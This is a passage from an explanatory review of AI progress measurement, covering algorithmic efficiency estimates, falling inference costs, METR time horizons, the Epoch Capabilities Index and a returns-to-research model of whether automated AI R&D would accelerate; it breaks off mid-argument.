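Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, which makes long trends hard to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They then assumed that

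capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

k measures how much extra compute improves a model's capability, and b measures the quality of its methods and data. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe gives an estimate of 0.168 for k. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

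The estimate's weak point is k, which comes from only 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold efficiency gain per year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold gain. The full uncertainty range is from no gain to a fiftyfold gain per year.

Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate, which Epoch AI includes in its list, measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score falls after some model has first reached it. The median across scores was a 16-fold reduction a year, and a weighted average was close to 60-fold. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Matching a score is easier than reaching it first, because later developers know it is reachable and can often train on the leading model's output. Newer models may also have had more training aimed at the benchmarks.

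The lowest figure comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model about the size of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 to a set error in the least time, with everyone using eight chips and the same data. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, compared the record-setting runs with the original GPT-2 and found that efficiency had grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2019. Nearly all the time saved since the contest began in 2024 came from doing fewer calculations, and only about 10% came from using the chips better.

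| Estimate | What it measures | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models on combined benchmarks | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Scher, 2025, median | Catching up with an existing score | 16-fold | 3 months |
| Scher, 2025, weighted average | Catching up with an existing score | About 60-fold | 2 months |
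| Gundlach, 2026 | Small models, with data and size fixed | 1.6-fold | 18 months |

Ho's best guess for all training is a tenfold efficiency gain each year, a doubling every 3.6 months, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and it supports only a rough estimate of several-fold a year. Most of the newer estimates are higher than the one from 2024, but that is weak evidence of acceleration because they use different tests and count some of the gains from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

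### Taking a language model apart

The 2024 estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions could account for that gain.

They began with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a model with an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs. The test model was a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. No single part made much difference:

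- Normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range. Doing it before each layer's main calculation instead of after gave a 1.87-fold gain.
- A newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, gave 1.67-fold.
- A newer way of encoding each token's position in the text gave 1.44-fold.
- A newer activation function, a formula that each layer applies to its numbers, gave 1.17-fold.
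- Different schedules for shrinking the adjustments during training changed efficiency by less than 5%.

The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues' modern Transformer differed from one built in the style of 2017 in four ways. Multiplying the gains measured for each change separately gives a 3.55-fold gain, but the measured gain from all four together was only 1.33-fold. They compare the problem to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a real Model T because the parts don't fit together, so the experiment would exaggerate the value of the modern engine.

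At this small scale, all the changes tested, including the switch from an older design to Transformers, together improved efficiency 7.9-fold. Estimates from other studies add further gains of about threefold from better data, twofold from mixture-of-experts models (in which each token passes through only part of the network), and 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens. These gains multiply to about 76-fold, which falls short of 22,000-fold by a factor of 290.

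### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the missing progress to two changes that help more as compute grows. The larger change was the Transformer. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one token at a time and carry forward a compressed summary. A Transformer can directly access every earlier token in its input.

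Scaling laws fitted to models trained at a range of sizes have an exponent of 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by 19% in a Transformer but only 14% in an LSTM. A Transformer can match an LSTM trained with compute C by using compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.28, nearly doubling each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold.

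In the experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating the curves gives a 77-fold advantage at 2017 compute levels. At 2023 levels, the projected advantage is 352-fold, even for a Transformer with a poor balance between model size and training data.

The other change was correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text. OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws had led developers to build models that were too large for the text they trained on, and DeepMind published the correction in 2022. The mistake had made little difference at the scale of OpenAI's experiments, but the loss in efficiency grew with compute. By 2023, fixing it made training about 3.7 times as efficient.

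All the improvements that work equally well at every scale added only 2.6-fold. Multiplying that by the 352-fold and 3.7-fold gains from the two scale-dependent changes gives roughly the paper's total of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Because the gains multiply, we can compare them in doublings. The move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for about 8.5 of the 11.7 doublings, or 72%, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%.

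The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data and many small inventions could explain the difference, but so could errors in the extrapolation. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% could put the total anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Few researchers have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, so better-tuned ones might also reduce the Transformer's advantage. The experiments are good evidence that this advantage grows with scale, but they don't establish how large it became.

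### If compute stopped growing

A single invention can look like years of steady progress if its benefit grows with scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) describes a hypothetical world where developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and then invent nothing else, but keep adding compute. Each year's models would beat LSTMs by a wider margin, and the usual method would count this as algorithmic progress.

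The measured rate therefore depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with more compute each year. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates how much efficiency would have improved without growth in compute. It uses an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, which had a higher total gain of 21,400-fold. With training compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, or about 7 doublings instead of 14. Forethought spreads these over eight years and gets a doubling time of 13 months instead of 7. Gundlach spreads the 155-fold gain over 11 years, which gives 18 months. Over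 either period, fixed compute would have halved the pace, and most of the remaining gain would still have come from the single switch to Transformers.

The effect may be even larger. Gundlach and colleagues assume mixture-of-experts models give a twofold gain at every scale, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. The gain is sevenfold at 10²² FLOP in one study and twentyfold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

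Compute also affects which improvements researchers discover. An idea that cuts the compute needed for a huge training run by 90% may save almost none in a small test, so a team without large computers could easily discard it. Small developers also benefit less from ideas that others have already found. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about twentyfold in total, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

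For these reasons, growth in training compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency are not independent. If companies stopped increasing training compute, efficiency would probably grow more slowly too. Forethought cautions that future progress at a fixed but very high level of compute could be faster than the past suggests, because today's largest computers may make possible improvements that nobody could have found at earlier scales. There is no direct evidence for this yet. The returns to research (r) depend on how much research effort it takes to find such improvements, which is a separate question.

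### How much of the gain is better data?

Scale-dependent algorithms can't explain all the efficiency gains. Ho notes that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. He also compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be nearly a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet the two designs are fairly similar. He thinks better data explains much of the difference in efficiency.

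Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) supports the claim in its title by comparing two open models. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on loosely filtered web pages. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are close to what benchmarks test. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. Part of the measured gain in efficiency therefore comes from training on material closer to the test. Much of that gain may be useful, since people want help with mathematics and code, but it doesn't mean that models learn everything faster.

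Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effect of better data from the effect of better model recipes. They took one published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. With 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, six years of improvement in data increased efficiency 12-fold, and improvement in recipes over the same period increased it 3.7-fold.

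Going from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 improved efficiency about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. That is a doubling time of 18 months, the same as in the NanoGPT contest. If the separate gains from recipe and data were fully independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold. Patel and Han conclude that data and recipes work mostly independently, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. The smaller combined gain suggests that their overlap matters more than the 88% figure implies.

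Data probably made a bigger difference in this experiment than it does for the largest models. Careful filtering helps a small model a lot because bad text takes up its limited capacity. A large model can learn from far more text, so strict filtering may leave it with too little. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, and filtering eventually makes results worse. Gundlach's work on GPT-2 suggests that how developers use data matters as well as its quality. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, while people who reproduce it today use a larger collection and train on it once. Gundlach attributes only about two- to fourfold of the gain since then to the quality of the text.

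Filtering has a limit, because most of the newer collections are different selections from the same crawl of the web. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, can improve efficiency further. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of Google's earlier model BERT with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. Distillation helps companies catch up with less compute, which is one reason Scher's rates are so high, but they can't use it to build the first model at a new level of ability.

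### A breakdown of a 600-fold saving

Byrnes sorts algorithmic progress into five kinds, and only some of them look like steady growth in efficiency:

- **Learning algorithms.** Apart from the Transformer and the corrected balance of model size and data, he thinks these have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.
- **Longer inputs.** New designs let models handle much longer documents without running out of memory. He considers this important but doesn't put a number on it.
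- **Optimisation for particular chips.** This work can make training several times cheaper, but it has a ceiling, since nobody can use more than 100% of a chip.
- **Data.** This includes text written by paid experts as well as synthetic data and distillation.
- **New abilities.** Training models to reason at length, or to work with images, changes what they can do, so a single efficiency figure describes it badly. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests, but they cost more to run.

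Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests a possible breakdown of sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from optimisation and eightfold from data. Excluding hardware, the improvement is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. The split is guesswork, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, but the 600-fold total shows that the savings can be large even for a small model.

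Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes doubts this and suspects some double counting. For example, a company might buy more chips and find that its training software now uses only 40% of their capacity, down from 60%. If its engineers then restore the figure to 60%, the company records a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. Anyone who multiplies that gain by the growth in the number of chips counts part of the same improvement twice. But Amodei can see unpublished results that Byrnes can't, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

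### The falling price of running a model

Training efficiency is often confused with the price of using a model, which has fallen even faster. A company can spend more to train a small model for longer and recover the money because each answer costs less to produce. Companies can also lower prices without any technical progress by cutting their profit margins.

Earlier estimates mostly used the price per token. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given benchmark score was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. But a reasoning model can have a lower price per token and still cost more per answer because it generates more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark. From 2024 to 2025, the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year among the models that offered the best value.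 On a test of advanced science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

To isolate the part due to algorithms, they looked at open models. Any company can host these, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of running them. After they also allowed for cheaper hardware, prices still fell about threefold a year. This is similar to the 2024 estimate for pre-training, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. Byrnes thinks the main cause of the price fall is distillation, in which small models learn from ever better large ones.

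Newer data show a faster decline. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and finds that the cost of achieving a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) compares this with DNA sequencing, computing, batteries and electricity, none of which became cheaper as quickly.

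In their best-known example, the price fell six times faster than the average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts this fall at about 725-fold, which works out to at least 80-fold a year.

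Part of the saving comes from models that need less reasoning to reach the same answer. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

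The best AI answers are still not cheap, even though prices have fallen. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the average cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. Falling prices mainly let companies run more copies of a model for the same money, or let each copy reason for longer.

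## Is AI capability rising faster than it used to?

By the two most widely used measures of capability, publicly released models have improved roughly twice as fast since 2024 as they did before. It is harder to tell whether progress sped up again in 2026, because many of the tests are now too easy for the best models.

One measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

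### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The length is the time a skilled person needs, whatever time the AI takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group arrives at the figure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.
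2. The model attempts each task six times, and a program grades the results. People check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success, p, falls as the length of the task, t, increases:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and β determines how steeply success falls as t increases. METR reads the 80% horizon from the same curve.

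According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, originally had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those figures give a β of about 0.8, and the curve predicts that GPT-5 would complete an eight-hour task about 26% of the time and reach 99% success only on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

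A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time on average, but its success rate varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems also don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. The people METR hires are new to each task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new employee than for someone who already knows the project.

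### From seven months to under four

GPT-2, from 2019, could complete tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. He gives these figures for later models:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
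| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The figure for GPT-5 is higher than METR's original estimate because METR re-estimated its time horizons in January 2026 using more tasks. The horizon's doubling time fell from about six months between GPT-4 and o1 to under four months between o1 and GPT-5.

Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but fits to more of the data also show acceleration. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After the January revision, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024.

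This counts as acceleration because the doubling time itself has shrunk. But the pace may have changed only once. The faster growth began around when companies started using much more reinforcement learning to train models to reason. *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. A company can increase that share tenfold only while it is small.

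METR tested whether the time horizon was following a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. An exponential fitted much better for models released between 2019 and March 2025. Most of the faster period came after that, so the test can't rule out continuing acceleration since then.

### Too few hard tasks

METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the following month and solved many of the hardest tasks.

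*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval extends much further above the 12-hour estimate than below it. Failures on medium-length tasks would have lowered the estimate, but only failures on very long tasks can set an upper limit, and the collection had few very long tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that it had 19 software tasks of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

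A single task can now change METR's estimate of a model's time horizon. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one might have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to something like eight hours or 20. The estimate for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, was about 4.9 hours, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Opus 4.6 was clearly better, but nobody could say whether its horizon was two or ten times as long. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

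Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but people have to do them first to measure how long they take. Lee notes that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and many experienced programmers would have to take a month off from their jobs to do it. So the human times for the longest tasks are often guesses.

Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in those estimates. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's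 horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. METR may have given the hardest tasks to its ablest people, for example, which would make its time estimates for those tasks too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

Each doubling may not be an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time a person needs to do it. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

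This probably strengthens the case for acceleration. Between GPT-4 and o1, the best models were on the easy part of the scale, and their time horizon doubled about every six months. Since then they have been on the harder part, and their horizon has doubled faster.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR updated its measurements on 20 November in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

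Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is faster than informed people expected. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave about a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. In April, Lee calculated that models would reach week-long tasks in 2027 if the horizon kept doubling every six or seven months. Some of the difference could come from the change in the tasks used, since the lengths of the new tasks are partly estimates.

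For the update, METR also tested models on work that requires judgement, because automating AI research would depend on it. In one exercise, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Yet the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reached a grade METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably some of the designs were competent but not worth running. In another exercise, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

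So models are getting better at judgement too, but we can't calculate a doubling time from grades given in words. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends to remain hard to establish on tasks without a clear right answer.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks produce a percentage, so scores have less room to rise as models improve. MMLU, a set of questions on subjects from history to law, was a standard test of language models for years. Lee lists scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. The gains shrank from 2.3 points to 1.5, but each closed about a third of the remaining distance to the practical limit, which is around 93.5% because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores cluster near the limit. They then replace it with a harder one, such as Humanity's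 Last Exam, on which the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% in April 2026. The percentages on the two tests don't show how much harder the new one is.

The ECI gets around this by using models that have taken more than one test. The method comes from Ho and colleagues, whose estimate of algorithmic efficiency relied on the same scale. They assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and α is how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%.

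Suppose α is 1 for both an easy test and a hard test. Model P scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, which we can set to 0. Model Q scores 88% on the easy test, which puts its capability at 2, and 50% on the hard test, so the hard test's difficulty is also 2. Model R has taken only the hard test and scores 73%, which puts its capability at 3. R is therefore three units more capable than P, even though they took no test in common. A computer estimates the values for all the models and benchmarks at once, choosing those that best fit 1,324 scores.

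The fit determines only differences in capability, and the size of those differences depends on the unit chosen. Adding 10 to every C and D would leave every predicted score unchanged, as would doubling every C and D and halving every α. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 130 and GPT-5 got 150. One point was therefore a twentieth of the capability difference between those two models, which were released 14 months apart.

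Ho and colleagues found that scores on their capability index predict METR's time horizons fairly well, accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of those horizons. By their formula, a model that scores one point higher can complete tasks that are about 17% longer.

### What the public scores show since 2024

On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus scored 1.67 a year later. GPT-5 reached 2.65 after another 17 months. Starting the comparison at GPT-4 exaggerates the acceleration, because GPT-4 was itself a large jump, which makes the following year look slow. In December 2025, Epoch AI fitted trend lines to the leading scores and found that they had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

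By the same formula, a gain of 8 points a year corresponds to time horizons growing about 3.5-fold a year, and 15 points to roughly tenfold growth. Both rates are very close to those others found directly from METR's tasks. The agreement is reassuring, but the two measures aren't independent, because the formula was fitted to METR's horizons and many of the same models appear in both.

The public scores give much less support to a second acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that released models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. He thinks that reading is wrong, but he relies on data about unreleased models from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. In November, Epoch AI moved the ECI to a new statistical model with better-justified margins of error, which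 should make it easier to tell a real change of pace from noise.

### Straight lines, curves and chosen tasks

Steady progress on the ECI appears as a straight line, but the same progress measured in time horizons appears as an exponential curve, because each extra ECI point multiplies the horizon. Neither measure shows the one true shape of AI progress, so whether it looks "exponential" or "linear" depends partly on the unit, as with Hutter's chess scores.

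A bend in the line is better evidence of acceleration than the line's overall shape, but stretching the scale can remove a bend too. If index points above 130 were smaller steps than those below, constant progress would look like acceleration. The time horizon has the advantage of being measured in time, a unit that exists outside the test. But an AI that could do everything human experts can, however long it took them, would have an infinite horizon, so the curve would have to rise steeply near that level even if the AI were improving at an ordinary pace.

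Even so, two scales built in different ways show progress speeding up at about the same time. A quirk of one scale probably wouldn't appear in the other, though a change in what companies train for could affect both.

Developers can raise a score without making a model better in general. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version of METR's collection had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for leading models in 2025, that their topics were public, and that many were cybersecurity contests. Training on such contests would have lengthened a model's horizon. The ECI is harder to raise this way because it draws on dozens of benchmarks, but it reduces every model to one number. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better at programming than their overall capability predicted and worse on a test involving images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite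 pattern. If all the companies concentrate on programming and mathematics, and most benchmarks test those subjects, the index will rise faster than ability in other areas.

Like Salvaggio, the technology writer Naam (2026) objects to the choice of tasks, arguing in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatic grading favours clear-cut ones. METR agrees that this matters. In its own follow-up work, models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program ran tests on it. In Naam's comparison, the 80% horizons that the ECI implies were 33 and 41 times as long as those that OpenAI and Google found on work inside their companies.

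That gap in level is very large, but it doesn't have to mean slower growth. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work also double every 3.6 months, they trail the benchmarks by only about a year and a half. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, each starting from a different level, which supports this view. Naam replies that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. Four months at one company is too little data to settle whether the gap is widening, but the answer matters more for the claim about rate than whether models can do a week's work or an hour's.

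### A test on real work

Epoch AI, which publishes the index, has also tested six models on real tasks from its own work (Kelly Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI *Publications*, November 2026). The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the ECI, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Epoch AI's staff do research and writing, so the test covers work that automatic grading leaves out. The organisation also has no obvious reason to want its own index to look misleading. But it is one small employer, and a model that just misses the standard fails the test just as one far below it does. Giving the same tasks to each new generation of models would show how fast they are approaching the standard.

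## Would AI that improves AI keep accelerating, or meet diminishing returns?

AI progress sped up around 2024, but a new training method can cause a one-time speedup. Progress will keep accelerating on its own only if each improvement in AI helps produce the next one sooner. Economists have a simple model of when that happens, and much of the argument about an intelligence explosion is about the value of r, the model's measure of returns to research.

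### How the model works

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth explain the idea with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One automated researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, so progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the one before.

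The general version is an equation that economists often use for innovation, and that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply to AI:

dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1−β)

S is the quality of AI software, R is research effort, and dS/dt is how fast software improves. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is lower, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

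Suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of R, in suitable units, and dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

(dS/dt) / S = S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows. Since r is defined as λ/β, the dividing line is r = 1. Every time S doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Here are three cases with λ = 1 and a first doubling of six months:

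| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Time to improve about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 20 months |
| 1 | Equally long | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 6, 12, 24, 48 | About 500 years |

At r = 2, S becomes infinite after about 20.5 months. That can't happen, so the model must break down before then.

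The step from S to R is easiest to justify when software becomes more efficient. If it becomes smarter instead, R rises in proportion only if a more capable AI does proportionately more research, which Chan and colleagues call a questionable assumption. One genius may achieve things that no number of mediocre researchers can, in which case the model underestimates the feedback.

### How large is r?

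Researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the research, because r is also the number of times software doubles in quality when cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency doubles three times while cumulative effort doubles twice, r is 1.5. Davidson and Eth mostly used estimates that Epoch AI made by comparing efficiency gains with the number of researchers in each field.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
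|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning problems) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of Epoch's fields, and its range extends from below 1 to above 1. The figure for algorithms in general, 4, is the roughest. It comes from dividing the median annual improvement in efficiency on problems with large datasets, 28%, by the annual growth in the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates, about 7%.

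Davidson and Eth then adjusted for what such estimates omit. Better post-training and new capabilities could each as much as double r, which raised their best guess to between 1 and 4. But past researchers had a growing supply of compute, so Davidson and Eth lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop running on a fixed stock of chips. These adjustments are educated guesses, and they are large enough to determine whether r is above or below 1.

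Newer estimates lean towards acceleration but don't settle the question. According to Chan and colleagues, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central values of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, one of them to 0.38. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people named on published papers, which misses people in neighbouring fields and work that companies keep secret.

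Most estimates of r also use the efficiency of training, but the number of automated researchers depends on how much compute a trained model needs to run. Growing compute probably inflates these estimates too. In Gundlach's data, efficiency would have grown about half as fast if training compute had stayed fixed. Halving an r of 1.4 gives 0.7, which changes the prediction from accelerating progress to slowing progress. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also warns that the simple model can overstate the case for runaway growth. On this evidence, r could easily be above or below 1.

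### How quickly would progress speed up?

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes four and a half months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, when a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes five weeks. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They also include Davidson and Eth, so the paper is not an independent check on the Forethought report.

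A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues themselves expect extra researchers to duplicate some work. Lowering λ while keeping r at 1.39 doesn't prevent the acceleration, but it makes it more gradual:

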